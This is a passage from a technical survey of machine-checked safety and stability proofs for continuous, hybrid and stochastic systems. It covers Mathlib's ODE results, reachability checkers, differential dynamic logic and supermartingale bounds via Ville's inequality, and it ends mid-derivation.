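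Proving a separate lemma, that a solution exists from every initial state for at least a short time, protects against this. If f is continuously differentiable, the lemma follows from a standard theorem. The thermostat's f is discontinuous, so trying to prove the lemma would expose the fault in the model.

### Lyapunov stability

An equilibrium is a state x* with f(x*) = 0. It is Lyapunov stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that trajectories starting within δ of x* stay within ε of it at all later times. It is asymptotically stable if trajectories starting close enough to x* also converge to it.

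A Lyapunov function V is zero at x*, positive elsewhere and non-increasing along trajectories. If one exists, x* is stable, and if V also strictly decreases away from x*, then x* is asymptotically stable. For the spring, V = x₁² + x₂² has derivative −2x₂². This shows that the origin is stable, but not that the weight comes to rest there, because the derivative is zero whenever the velocity is. If we use V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² instead, the derivative is −V, so V shrinks as e^(−t) and the weight converges to the origin.

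Convergence describes a solution's behaviour as time goes to infinity, so the solution must exist for all future time. For example, the equation ẋ = x² has an equilibrium at 0. Solutions that start below 0 rise towards it, while solutions that start above 0 go to infinity in finite time. If asymptotic stability were defined using only solutions that exist for all future time, the definition would exclude those that start above 0, and 0 would wrongly count as asymptotically stable. A sound definition must therefore require solutions to exist for all future time, and a stability proof must show that they do.

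### What Mathlib contains

Local existence is well covered. The central result is the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, and its hypotheses appear in Mathlib's *Picard-Lindelöf (Cauchy-Lipschitz) Theorem*. For an equation ẋ = f(t, x) near a point x₀, the hypotheses are that, in the ball of radius a around x₀:

- f is Lipschitz in x, with some constant K;
- f is continuous in t;
- the speed ‖f‖ is at most L;
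- L times the duration is at most a.

The last hypothesis ensures that a trajectory cannot leave the ball in the time available. The proof starts from any curve α and repeatedly replaces it with x₀ + ∫ f(τ, α(τ)) dτ. After n rounds, the distance between two curves at time t is at most (K|t − t₀|)ⁿ/n! times their original distance, where t₀ is the starting time. As n grows, all curves therefore converge to a single one, which solves the equation.

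Yin and Kudryashov (2026), in *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean*, explain why they replaced a with a − r in the last hypothesis of this theorem. With this change, one set of constants gives solutions on the same time interval from every starting point within r of x₀. These solutions form a local flow, a map from starting state and time to the resulting state. With the textbook hypothesis, the user would have to find constants for each starting point and then show that they can be chosen uniformly. Mathlib's *Existence and uniqueness of solutions to ODEs* lists versions in which the flow is continuous, or Lipschitz in the starting state.

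One application of the theorem covers only a short time. For ẋ = x² from x₀ = 1, the speed bound on a ball of radius a is (1 + a)², so the theorem guarantees a solution up to time a/(1 + a)². This is largest at a = 1, where it equals 1/4, but the solution exists until time 1. For the damped spring, whose solutions exist for all time, one application with the Euclidean distance covers at most about 0.62 time units, whatever constants are chosen. Covering a longer time requires applying the theorem again from the endpoint and joining the pieces.

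Mathlib has the tool for the barrier theorem in the file on Grönwall's inequality, which turns a bound on a function's derivative into a bound on the function. According to Mathlib's *Grönwall's inequality*, if a continuous real function b starts at or below δ and its rate of increase is at most K·b + ε, then for K ≠ 0 it stays at or below

δ·e^(Kt) + (ε/K)(e^(Kt) − 1).

For K = 0 the bound is δ + εt. Setting all three constants to zero gives the step in the first soundness theorem which shows that b stays at or below zero if it starts there and never increases. A Lean proof still needs the chain rule and the comparison with the unsafe set. Setting only δ and ε to zero gives another soundness theorem, with the condition Ḃ(x) ≤ K·B(x) at every state. This condition lets B rise towards zero from below, but more and more slowly. The false certificate x³ fails it for every K.

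Grönwall's inequality also bounds the distance between solutions of two slightly different models, which is one way to justify a simplified model. However, the bound grows exponentially with time. If two models of the spring start in the same state and their rates of change differ by at most 0.01, their solutions are within about 0.025 of each other after one time unit. After five, the bound is about 20, which is useless when the unsafe disc is 1.5 away. The strict barrier tolerated a force fifty times larger for unlimited time because its proof uses the friction, which Grönwall's inequality does not take into account.

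Uniqueness of solutions also follows from Grönwall's inequality, since two exact solutions that start at the same point have δ = ε = 0 and therefore remain equal. Yin and Kudryashov point out that Isabelle's libraries instead obtain uniqueness as part of the existence proof. In Mathlib, a user who has found a solution by any means can prove it unique without using the existence theorem.

| Result | Status in Lean, mid-2026 | Typical use |
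|---|---|---|
| Local existence | In Mathlib | Showing that a safety claim is not empty |
| Uniqueness for Lipschitz f | In Mathlib | Defining a flow; non-strict barrier conditions |
| Grönwall's inequality | In Mathlib | Barrier theorems; comparing two models |
| Local flow, continuous and Lipschitz in the starting state | In Mathlib | Uncertain starting states over short times |
| Solutions for all time on compact manifolds | In Yin and Kudryashov's formalization | Systems whose states form a closed, bounded surface |
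| Solutions for all time in ordinary space | Missing from Mathlib | Stability and convergence |
| Flow differentiable in the starting state | In progress (Yin and Kudryashov) | Sensitivity to the starting state |
| Carathéodory existence theorem | Missing from Mathlib | Control inputs that jump |

The result for compact manifolds has limited use because it does not cover systems as simple as a pendulum. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary space near each point. The pendulum's angle is a point on a circle, which is a compact manifold, but its state also includes its velocity, which has no upper limit. The state space is therefore a cylinder, which is not compact.

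Mathlib lacks the theorem that, in ordinary space, a solution confined to a closed, bounded region where f is well behaved can be continued forever. Lyapunov functions often provide such a region. Mathlib already has local existence and uniqueness theorems, so filling the gap looks like routine library work and would be a reasonable task for an automated prover. Linear systems don't need the missing theorem, because their solutions can be written explicitly with a matrix exponential.

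Isabelle is ahead of Lean in formalizing differential equations. Its library entry *Ordinary Differential Equations* includes global existence, a flow that depends differentiably on the starting state, and algorithms that compute rigorous enclosures of solutions. Yin and Kudryashov's work has no computational part, but it covers infinite-dimensional spaces and manifolds, whereas earlier formalizations were limited to n-dimensional space. They believe theirs is the first formalization of these theorems on manifolds in any proof assistant.

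### A control-theory library for Lean

*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) builds stability theory on top of Mathlib. Doll and Shames write that, as far as they know, their library is the first formalization of stability theory in Lean. They wanted a single definition of stability for both points and sets in continuous, discrete and hybrid systems.

Doll and Shames define stability using filters. A filter on a space is a collection of its subsets that includes the whole space, the intersection of any two of its members, and every set that contains a member. The neighbourhood filter of a point x* consists of all sets that contain some open set around x*. Doll and Shames call a filter stable under a map Φ(t, x), which gives the state at time t when starting from x, if for every set S in the filter there is a set S′ in the filter such that trajectories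 starting in S′ stay in S. For the neighbourhood filter of a point, this is the usual ε-δ definition of stability. Replacing the point with a compact set K gives stability of a whole set, such as the loop that a patrolling robot should follow. Time can be real-valued or whole-numbered.

By their Lyapunov theorem for sets, K is stable if V is continuous, is zero exactly on K and positive elsewhere, and never increases along trajectories, and if the set of states with V ≤ δ₀ is compact for some δ₀ > 0.

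First, for every neighbourhood S of K there is a δ > 0 such that S contains all states with V ≤ δ. If not, one could pick a sequence of states aₙ outside S with V(aₙ) tending to zero. The sequence eventually stays in the compact set, so a subsequence converges. V is zero at the limit, so the limit is in K and the subsequence eventually enters S, contradicting the choice of aₙ.

Second, a trajectory that starts with V ≤ δ keeps V ≤ δ, because V never increases. This is the first barrier theorem with B = V − δ.

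The argument does not use continuous motion, so it also covers systems that jump. This extension relies on the compactness hypothesis. For example, the discrete system that sends x to 1/x and fixes 0 is not stable at 0, since it sends 0.01 to 100. Yet V = x²/(1 + x⁴) is continuous, is zero only at 0, and never increases, because it has the same value at x and 1/x. The theorem does not apply because V is also small far from the origin, so no set of the form V ≤ δ₀ with δ₀ > 0 is compact.

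The library also contains LaSalle's invariance principle, which can prove convergence when V does not strictly decrease. Under suitable compactness assumptions, trajectories approach the largest set of states within V̇ = 0 that the system never leaves. For the spring with V = x₁² + x₂², V̇ = 0 exactly when the velocity is zero. The spring moves the weight whenever it is displaced, so only the trajectory at rest at the origin stays at zero velocity, and every trajectory converges there. Cohen and Rouhling formalized LaSalle's principle in Rocq in 2017, and Doll and Shames use the same argument in Lean.

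The small-gain theorem handles systems connected in a loop. A component has gain γ and bias β if the size of its output up to any time t is at most γ times the size of its input up to that time, plus β. Suppose two components feed each other, with external inputs e₁ and e₂ and internal signals u₁ and u₂. Then

‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖e₁‖ + γ₂‖u₂‖ + β₂ and ‖u₂‖ ≤ ‖e₂‖ + γ₁‖u₁‖ + β₁.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

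(1 − γ₁γ₂)‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖e₁‖ + γ₂(‖e₂‖ + β₁) + β₂.

If γ₁γ₂ < 1, dividing by 1 − γ₁γ₂ gives a bound on u₁. With gains of 2 and 0.4, the loop can amplify e₁ at most fivefold. The calculation requires ‖u₁‖ to be finite, so engineers measure signals only up to time t.

Textbooks usually assume that the loop is well posed, meaning that every pair of external inputs determines the internal signals. Doll and Shames drop this assumption by treating the loop as a relation, the set of all inputs and internal signals that satisfy the loop's equations. This makes the proof easier to formalize, but the theorem, like the safety definition, can now hold vacuously. If a component switches abruptly between +1 and −1, as an ideal thermostat does, the equations may have no solution, which leaves no signals for the bound to constrain. Anyone who relies on the theorem should prove separately that the signals exist.

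Jasim and Veres had formalized the small-gain theorem in Isabelle in 2017. According to Doll and Shames, Lean's advantage over both predecessors is that Mathlib is a single library. Analysis is divided among competing libraries in Rocq, and between a core library and a federated archive in Isabelle. A Lean user can thus combine LaSalle's principle and the small-gain theorem without translating definitions. Doll and Shames also contrast their library with KeYmaera X, which handles systems that mix continuous motion with switching and uses external tools such as Mathematica and SMT solvers.

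Lean compares less favourably on the differential equations themselves. Doll and Shames acknowledge that nobody can yet fully prove in Lean that a fixed point of a general differential equation is stable, because Mathlib lacks a global existence theorem. They prove stability for ẋ = −rx, where the solution is e^(−rt) times the starting state, and for minima of Hamiltonian systems, which conserve energy. For a general nonlinear system, they have to assume the flow. They also need the Carathéodory theorem, which gives solutions when an input jumps over time, to turn a differential equation with inputs into a component for the small-gain theorem. They plan to develop global existence and the Carathéodory theorem and contribute them to Mathlib.

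An automated prover working in Lean can already start on a safety proof for a smooth system, because both barrier theorems follow in a few steps from results in Mathlib. It then only has to prove the inequality for the particular B. A stability proof for most nonlinear systems first needs a piece of general theory that Mathlib lacks. Both proofs also depend on people having written the right definitions. Doll and Shames warn that a slight change to a definition can make a wrong statement provable, and the condition on B = 0 could be changed this slightly by confusing < with ≤.

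## Reachable sets, and systems that switch modes

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing trajectories, but someone has to find the certificate. Reachability analysis doesn't need one. A program divides the time horizon into short steps and computes, for each step, a set containing every state the system can be in during that step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe up to the end of the horizon. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the computed sets also include states the system can't reach, and the overlap may contain only those.

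### Enclosing one time step

Take the equation ẋ = −x, which describes how the excess temperature of a cooling object falls. Suppose x starts between 0.9 and 1.1 and the step is h = 0.1. The program first needs a rough box that is valid for the whole step. It guesses B = [0.78, 1.1] and checks the guess:

1. For x in B, the rate −x is between −1.1 and −0.78.
2. Within 0.1 time units, x therefore changes by an amount between −0.11 and 0.
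3. Starting from [0.9, 1.1], x stays in [0.79, 1.1], which lies inside B.

A fixed-point theorem justifies the first line's assumption that x is in B, so the argument is not circular. The check shows that the integral map from the proof of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem sends curves in B to curves in B, so one of those curves is a fixed point of the map and therefore a solution. A successful check also proves that a solution exists for the whole step, which rules out the empty safety claims described earlier. For ẋ = x², no series of successful steps can get past the time at which the solution becomes infinite.

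B is too wide to be a good starting set for the next step, so the program tightens it with a Taylor expansion:

x(h) = x(0) + h·ẋ(0) + (h²/2)·ẍ(s), for some time s within the step.

Here ẋ = −x, so ẍ = x. Since x(s) is in B, the last term is between 0.005 × 0.78 = 0.0039 and 0.005 × 1.1 = 0.0055. The rest is x(0) − 0.1·x(0), and the result depends on how the program evaluates it:

- Term by term, [0.9, 1.1] − [0.09, 0.11] = [0.79, 1.01]. With the remainder, this gives [0.7939, 1.0155].
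- With x(0) factored out first, 0.9 × [0.9, 1.1] = [0.81, 0.99]. With the remainder, this gives [0.8139, 0.9955].

The true set is e^(−0.1) × [0.9, 1.1], or about [0.8144, 0.9953], so the factored version is almost exact.

Rounding can leave out reachable states. If the program rounded the upper end from 0.9955 down to 0.995, the interval would exclude the trajectory that starts at 1.1, which is at about 0.9953 after the step. Rigorous programs therefore round lower ends down and upper ends up.

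### Why boxes grow when the true set shrinks

The true set shrank from a width of 0.2 to 0.181, but the naive box grew to 0.2216. The box's upper end comes from subtracting 0.1 × 0.9 from 1.1, as if x could be 0.9 and 1.1 at once. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent, which also explains the loose bound on relu(x) + relu(−x) earlier. Each naive step multiplies the width by at least 1.105, so after ten steps the box is at least 0.54 wide, while the true set is 0.074 wide.

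Factoring cannot fix every case. The spring without friction, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁, rotates a square of starting states around the origin. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. If the program draws a new box after every eighth of a turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the square after a full turn, although the true set is back where it started. With shorter steps, this ratio grows toward e^(2π), about 535.

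Programs therefore use shapes that can tilt or bend with the flow. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, offers several, including zonotopes (linear images of a cube) and Taylor models (Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, CORA manual).

A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state z and the time t, plus a remainder interval. For the cooling object, the polynomial could be z − zt. The program keeps this as a formula, so it never treats the two occurrences of z as independent during the step, and it needs intervals only for the small remainder.

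Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, give an example for ẋ = x², with z between 1 and 1.25 and a step of 1/8. The candidate polynomial is r = z + z²t and the candidate remainder is [−1/8, 1/8]. The check has the same structure as the one for the box:

1. Take any curve r + e whose error e stays in [−1/8, 1/8]. During the step, r is between 1 and 1.5.
2. The curve's rate of change should be (r + e)² = r² + 2re + e². The last two terms together lie in [−3/8, 25/64].
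3. Integrating from z gives r + z³t² + z⁴t³/3, plus t times that interval.
4. The new error therefore lies in [−3/64, 21/256], or about [−0.047, 0.082], which is inside [−1/8, 1/8].

Every solution thus stays within 1/8 of the polynomial, and the narrower interval from the last line can replace the original remainder.

### The Grönwall error estimate

The Grönwall bound for two slightly different models also applies to the output of an ordinary numerical solver, which offers a shortcut here. Suppose the solver's curve y(t) starts within δ of the true solution x(t) and its rate of change differs from f(y) by at most ε. If f has Lipschitz constant K > 0, the distance between the curves is at most δ·e^(Kt) + (ε/K)(e^(Kt) − 1). A Lean proof needs only valid values for δ, ε and K, but exponential growth again limits the bound's use. With K = 5 and a horizon of 2 time units, the initial error is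 multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a sensor error of 0.001 adds about 22 to the bound.

For some systems this bound is exact. Under ẋ = 5x, two nearby states do move 22,000 times further apart, so no valid bound can be smaller. But ẋ = −5x has the same Lipschitz constant, and there the distance shrinks by a factor of 22,000, so the bound is too large by a factor of about 485 million. K measures how strongly the rate depends on the state, but not whether that dependence pushes trajectories apart or together. The naive boxes have the same defect. For ẋ = −x, where K = 1, their width grows about as fast as e^t.

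### The Lorenz attractor in Isabelle

The Lorenz equations model convection with three variables and have chaotic trajectories. In *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, Tucker (2002) proved that they have a strange attractor, as Edward Lorenz had conjectured. The proof depends on a program that divides sets of states into small pieces and tracks each piece using interval arithmetic with directed rounding. The C++ program was not formally verified, and Immler (2015) reports that Tucker found and fixed bugs in it.

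Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, certified Tucker's computations with a solver he had proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. The solver combines Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate f at several points per step to avoid higher derivatives, with affine arithmetic, which represents each quantity as a linear expression in shared error variables. The cooling object's starting state x becomes 1 + 0.1e, with e between −1 and 1. Then x − 0.1x is 0.9 + 0.09e, whose range is [0.81, 0.99]. This is the same range that the factored expression gives, but affine arithmetic finds it without factoring.

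Immler also formalized Poincaré maps, which send a point on a chosen surface to the place where its trajectory next crosses that surface, so the verification covers abstract theory as well as numerical code. Immler's verification certifies the numerical part of Tucker's argument, which a human referee could not have checked by hand.

### Switching between modes

A heater with a thermostat has two modes, on and off. A hybrid automaton models such a system. Each mode has its own differential equation and a region of states in which the system may stay in that mode. Each jump between modes has a guard, the condition under which the jump may happen, and possibly a reset that changes the state.

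The thermostat in the previous section had no solutions because it switched at a single temperature. Using two thresholds fixes this. While the heater is on, the deviation x rises at rate 1 as long as x ≤ 0.5, and the heater may switch off once x ≥ 0.5. While it is off, x falls at rate 1 as long as x ≥ −0.5, and the heater may switch on once x ≤ −0.5. Starting at 0, x moves back and forth between the thresholds.

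Hybrid models introduce new ways for a safety claim to be empty. Suppose someone mistypes the guard for switching off a heater as x ≥ 0.6. The mode "on" cannot continue past 0.5, and the jump is impossible before 0.6, so the model has no behaviour after x reaches 0.5. A prover can still prove that x never exceeds 0.5, even though the real heater would keep heating. In a model of a bouncing ball, if the first flight takes one second and each later flight takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many bounces fit into two seconds. No sequence of flights and bounces reaches time 3, so any safety claim about time 3 is vacuously true.

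Enclosures also become harder to compute, because the states in a box reach a guard at different times. After one step, some may have jumped while others have not, so the program has to intersect the box with the guard and follow both groups. TUM's *CORA* page lists multiple methods for computing this intersection.

### Differential dynamic logic and KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for hybrid systems. It works in differential dynamic logic, or dL, where the formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of the hybrid program α. A hybrid program can contain assignments, tests, choices, loops and differential equations. For the damped spring, one can write

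x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 → [x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂] x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.

If the state starts in the unit disc, it stays there. A rule for differential invariants reduces the proof to the inequality −2x₂² ≤ 0, the same calculation as for the barrier certificate. A program with a loop also needs an invariant that every jump preserves. For the thermostat, −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 is enough.

That rule cannot prove some true invariants. Under ẋ = −x, a positive x stays positive, but x decreases, so its derivative has the wrong sign for the rule. A differential ghost, an extra variable that exists only in the proof, solves this. Here the ghost is y, with ẏ = y/2. The derivative of xy² is then −xy² + 2xy·(y/2) = 0. If y starts at a value that makes xy² equal to 1, xy² stays equal to 1, so x must stay positive.

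*Differential Equation Axiomatization* (Platzer and Tan, 2018) proved that ghosts and a few further axioms make dL complete for real arithmetic invariants, meaning that every true invariant described by polynomial equations and inequalities has a proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) adds that every false one has a disproof and that an algorithm can decide between the two. dL can therefore disprove the claim that x³ ≤ 0 persists under ẋ = 1, which the unsound barrier condition in the previous section would have accepted. *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization* (2019) extends the completeness result beyond polynomials to Noetherian functions.

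These theorems concern an invariant that someone has already proposed, and give no method for finding one that contains the initial states and excludes the unsafe ones. For hybrid systems as a whole, the *Overview* gives only relative completeness, meaning that every valid dL formula follows from valid formulas about differential equations. No procedure can prove all of those formulas about differential equations.

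KeYmaera X accepts a proof only if its small kernel can derive it from the axioms, and the Isabelle entry *Differential Dynamic Logic* in the Archive of Formal Proofs proves the underlying calculus sound. These checks matter because, according to *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022), many of the techniques used there had predecessors that turned out to be unsound.

The arithmetic is less well protected. Once KeYmaera X has reduced a claim to polynomial inequalities, it sends them to Mathematica or the SMT solver Z3 and relies on the answer. A bug in either program could lead KeYmaera X to accept a false theorem.

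Isabelle uses computer algebra more safely. In *Certifying Differential Equation Solutions from Computer Algebra Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (2021), the algebra system supplies a candidate solution, which Isabelle must certify before using. This works well because differentiating a candidate formula is much easier than finding one. *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) includes such a link to the Wolfram language and applies its methods to benchmarks from ARCH, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. In one benchmark, a moving point turns at a constant rate, and Isabelle proves in a single line that its speed stays constant.

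### A Taylor-model checker in Lean

Immler verified the solver, so any improvement to its algorithm requires new proofs. Qian and Platzer instead verify the output of solvers. Ariadne, Flow\* and JuliaReach compute Taylor models with fast but formally unverified code. A checker in Lean then tests that each step passes the containment test and that the set at the end of each step lies inside the starting set of the next. Qian and Platzer proved once, in Lean, that the safety claim holds whenever the checker accepts.

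One of their test problems is the Van der Pol oscillator, ẋ = y and ẏ = (1 − x²)y − x. The claim is that if x starts between 1.25 and 1.55 and y between 2.35 and 2.45, y stays below 2.75 for 7 time units. Ariadne needed 372 steps, and Lean checked them in about 16 seconds.

Qian and Platzer extracted 17 certificates for eight problems from the ARCH competition. The checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow\* and JuliaReach, eight of them at the first step. A rejection alone doesn't show that an enclosure is wrong, because a correct enclosure can fail the containment test. But the rejections led Qian and Platzer to two real errors, both on the equation ẋ = x². Flow\* reported a system as safe although one of its trajectories broke the safety condition. The solver behind JuliaReach returned an interval for x(1/8) that misses the true value, 8/7, by about 0.0000018,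 which is about 76 times the interval's width.

The Lean checker is also much faster than a version that Qian and Platzer built in KeYmaera X. Lean checked the largest certificate, which has 134,888 steps and takes up 767 MiB, in about 31 minutes. KeYmaera X needed almost nine minutes for the first ten steps, and at that rate the whole certificate would take about 80 days. On most other problems, KeYmaera X could not finish a single step in a reasonable time.

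That large certificate also shows why reachability shouldn't be used for everything. It certifies that x + y + z stays within 0.00001 of 1 in Robertson's model of a chemical reaction, where x, y and z are concentrations. The three rates of change add up to zero, so the sum never changes. The rule for differential invariants proves this in one step, without enclosures.

The Lean checker is fast because it runs as compiled code, through a command called `native_decide` that adds an axiom stating that the compiled program gave the right answer. The guarantee therefore depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The KeYmaera X version avoids that dependence but relies on Z3 or Mathematica. Qian and Platzer also proved that any Taylor model that passes the containment test with some margin has a proof in dL. This is surprising because dL has no fixed-point theorem among its axioms. It instead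 has a rule that serves the same purpose: if a quantity starts at or above zero, and is strictly positive for as long as it is not negative, then it stays positive. The guess [0.78, 1.1] for the cooling object has no margin at its upper end, but [0.78, 1.11] would.

The checker handles only polynomial equations. A pendulum's equation contains a sine, but it becomes polynomial if the sine and cosine of the angle are treated as extra variables with their own polynomial equations. The starting box must then contain the right values of both functions, so the proof again needs rigorous bounds on them.

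### Numerical bounds and hybrid systems in Lean

Lean's support for rigorous numerics improved in 2026. In February, *DSLean* (2026) reported that Lean still lacked developed results about floating-point numbers. It provides a tactic that sends an interval bound to the external solver Gappa, translates Gappa's proof from Rocq into Lean, and has Lean check the result. This is slower than compiled code but requires no trust in Gappa. *FloatLib* (2026), a library of verified floating-point arithmetic, was available by September and supplies the rounding bounds in Qian and Platzer's checker. *Lean Pool* (2026), an AI-maintained archive of formalized mathematics, also lists a project on verified interval arithmetic for real numbers, written for a much older version of Lean.

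Transcendental functions such as exponentials, logarithms and sines are the weakest point. A search of arXiv in late 2026 found no Lean library devoted to bounding them, but one may exist, since the search did not cover GitHub or Mathlib's documentation. At least one project appears to have made its own bounds. *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026) describes a Lean proof whose numerical inequalities use logarithm certificates generated by a program. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not rely on compiled code. A safety proof with an exponential in its certificate could use the same approach, but its author would have to build the bounds first.

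| Ingredient | In Lean, late 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds on arithmetic expressions | Tactic that translates proofs from an external solver | Needs the solver installed |
| Floating-point arithmetic | Separate verified library | Fast evaluation relies on the compiler |
| Bounds on exponentials, logarithms and sines | Certificates made for single projects | No dedicated library found on arXiv |
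| Taylor models | Checker for certificates from external tools | Polynomial equations only; relies on the compiler |
| Hybrid systems | Several separate projects | Different formalisms |

Lean has several recent projects on hybrid systems but no common foundation for them. *Repeated Binary Direct Collinear Impacts Under Incremental Contact Laws With Residual Indentation* (Milehins and Marghitu, 2026) lists four projects besides Doll and Shames's library: two called dLean, at least one of which formalizes dL; CORALean, a formalization of CORA; and SHSLib, for hybrid systems with random behaviour. Qian and Platzer's checker builds on one of the dLean projects. Web searches found no project pages for CORALean or dLean, so it is unclear how much they prove.

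Milehins and Marghitu used none of these. They study two bodies that collide repeatedly, in a framework where time is a pair (t, j): t is ordinary time and j is the number of jumps so far. As far as they know, nobody had formalized this framework in Lean, so they wrote a small library for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did most of the formalization under their guidance. The verified results include the continuity of the contact force and, under suitable assumptions, the existence of complete solutions, meaning solutions that do not stop early.

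They also proved that the model can have several solutions from the same starting state. In one example, two bodies rebound and move apart; the contact ends in one solution, but in another it formally continues forever while transmitting no force. Milehins and Marghitu use two rules from outside the model to choose between such solutions. A safety theorem about all solutions would cover the physical one, but it might be harder to prove because it must also cover the others. If we proved only that some solution is safe, the physical one could still be unsafe.

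## Probability bounds for models that move in discrete steps

Reachability analysis cannot prove the tank claim. The disturbance w is Gaussian and has no maximum size, so after one step every temperature is possible, including the unsafe ones. A proof has to show that the tank is unlikely to reach an unsafe temperature, which requires a probability distribution over whole histories of the tank.

### From one step to whole histories

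The tank's Markov kernel κ assigns to each state x the Gaussian distribution κ(x) with mean 0.9x and variance 0.01. The definition of a kernel in Mathlib has two parts:

```lean
structure Kernel (X Y : Type*) [MeasurableSpace X] [MeasurableSpace Y] where
  toFun : X → Measure Y
  measurable' : Measurable toFun
```

The last line requires that, for every measurable set of next states, the probability of landing in it is a measurable function of x. This is needed to combine two steps. The probability that x₁ lies in a set A₁ and x₂ in a set A₂ is the integral of κ(x₁)(A₂) over all x₁ in A₁, which is defined only if κ(x₁)(A₂) is measurable in x₁. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) puts the code on kernels and their properties at about 10,000 lines.

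Repeating the integration gives the probability of any event that depends on finitely many steps. An event such as "the tank never becomes unsafe" depends on infinitely many, and the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends the probabilities to these events. Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, explains how he added the theorem to the library. The hard part is to show that no probability disappears in the limit. Take a shrinking sequence of events, each depending on finitely many steps, and suppose all their probabilities are at least some ε > 0. The proof has to find a history that lies in every one of them:

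1. The probability of each event is an average over the next state x₁. Some x₁ therefore keeps the probabilities of all the events at ε or more.
2. The same argument, starting from x₁, gives a suitable x₂, then x₃, and so on.
3. Each event depends on only finitely many steps. Once those steps are fixed, its probability is 0 or 1, and since it is at least ε, it is 1. The history x₁, x₂, … therefore lies in the event.

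An extension theorem of Carathéodory then supplies the probability measure on infinite histories.

In Marion's version, the distribution of the next state may depend on the whole history. Guaranteed-safe AI needs this because Dalrymple and colleagues let a policy use all its past observations.

Much of the difficulty came from details that textbooks ignore. Lean treats X × (Y × Z) and (X × Y) × Z as different types, so composing three kernels in two different orders gives objects that Lean cannot compare. Marion avoided this by using kernels that take the history up to one time and return the history up to another. He also found that, at this level of generality, there is no proof of the obvious statement that a random history continuing a given past agrees with that past with probability 1. The set of histories that disagree may not be measurable, so he proved an equation between two distributions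 instead.

The definition of a supermartingale also requires a formal notion of what is known at each step. Let Fₙ be the collection of events that depend only on the states up to step n. The growing sequence F₀, F₁, … is called a filtration. The conditional expectation of a quantity Y given Fₙ is a quantity that depends only on the states up to step n and has the same integral as Y over every event in Fₙ. Mathlib's *Conditional expectation* constructs it for any integrable Y, but this definition gives no formula for computing it.

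Marion proved that when kernels generate the history, the conditional expectation of Y given the history up to step n is the average of Y over all the continuations that the kernels generate. Mathlib includes this result as `condExp_traj` in its formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. Safety proofs need it because engineers check a certificate by computing an integral against the kernel κ, while supermartingale theorems are stated in terms of conditional expectations.

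### Ville's inequality

A process X₀, X₁, … is a supermartingale if, for every step n, the expected value of Xₙ₊₁ given the history up to step n is at most Xₙ. Mathlib's *Martingales* also requires each Xₙ to depend only on the history up to step n and to be integrable, meaning that its absolute value has a finite expectation.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, applies to supermartingales that are never negative. For every a > 0,

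P(Xₙ ≥ a for some n) ≤ E[X₀]/a.

A gambler who starts with £1, never borrows and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100. Markov's inequality gives the same 1% bound for a single moment chosen in advance, but adding up this bound over ten moments gives 10%. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy, 2025) describes Ville's inequality as a generalization of Markov's that avoids this addition.

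*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating the probability of rare events, gives a short proof:

1. Fix a number of steps N. Let τ be the first step at which X is at least a, or N if this has not happened by then.
2. By the optional stopping theorem, stopping a supermartingale at such a time cannot raise its expected value, so E[X_τ] ≤ E[X₀].
3. If X reaches a by step N, then X_τ ≥ a. Otherwise X_τ ≥ 0. Hence E[X_τ] is at least a times the probability of reaching a by step N.
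4. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound for N steps, and letting N grow gives it for all time.

The third step fails if X can be negative. Suppose the gambler bets £1 on each toss of a fair coin and can borrow without limit. Starting with £1, the gambler eventually reaches £2 with probability 1, although the formula would give at most 1/2. If the gambler has to stop at zero, the probability is exactly 1/2.

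The bound is often loose because its proof ignores how far X may jump past a and discards whatever value X has in histories that never reach a. *Proof of Ville's inequality* (Ramdas, 2018) accounts for the jumps by dividing the bound by the average overshoot. *The Exact Ville Identity* (de la Pena and Klass, 2026) replaces the inequality with an exact formula.

### Two proofs of the tank claim

Let B be a function of the state that is never negative and is at least λ > 0 on unsafe states. Suppose one step raises its expected value by at most c ≥ 0, whatever the current state. B(xₙ) may then rise on average, so it need not be a supermartingale. Adding an allowance for the increases still to come makes it one. For a horizon of N steps, let

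Mₙ = B(xₙ) + c(N − n).

In one step, the expected value of B rises by at most c and the allowance falls by c, so M is a supermartingale up to step N. It starts at B(x₀) + cN, and it is at least λ whenever the state is unsafe. By Ville's inequality, the probability that B reaches λ within N steps is at most

(B(x₀) + cN)/λ.

The condition on B only has to hold at safe states, because the proof can freeze the system as soon as it becomes unsafe.

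One choice of B for the tank is x². The disturbance w has mean 0 and variance 0.01, so the expected value of (0.9x + w)² is 0.81x² + 0.01, which exceeds x² by at most 0.01. With c = 0.01, λ = 1, x₀ = 0 and N = 10, the bound is 0.1. The tank claim requires a probability below 0.001, so this bound is a hundred times too large.

The other certificate is V = exp(9.5x²), which grows by a factor instead of a fixed amount. Write m = 0.9x. The density of w is proportional to exp(−50w²), so the expected value of V after one step involves the exponent

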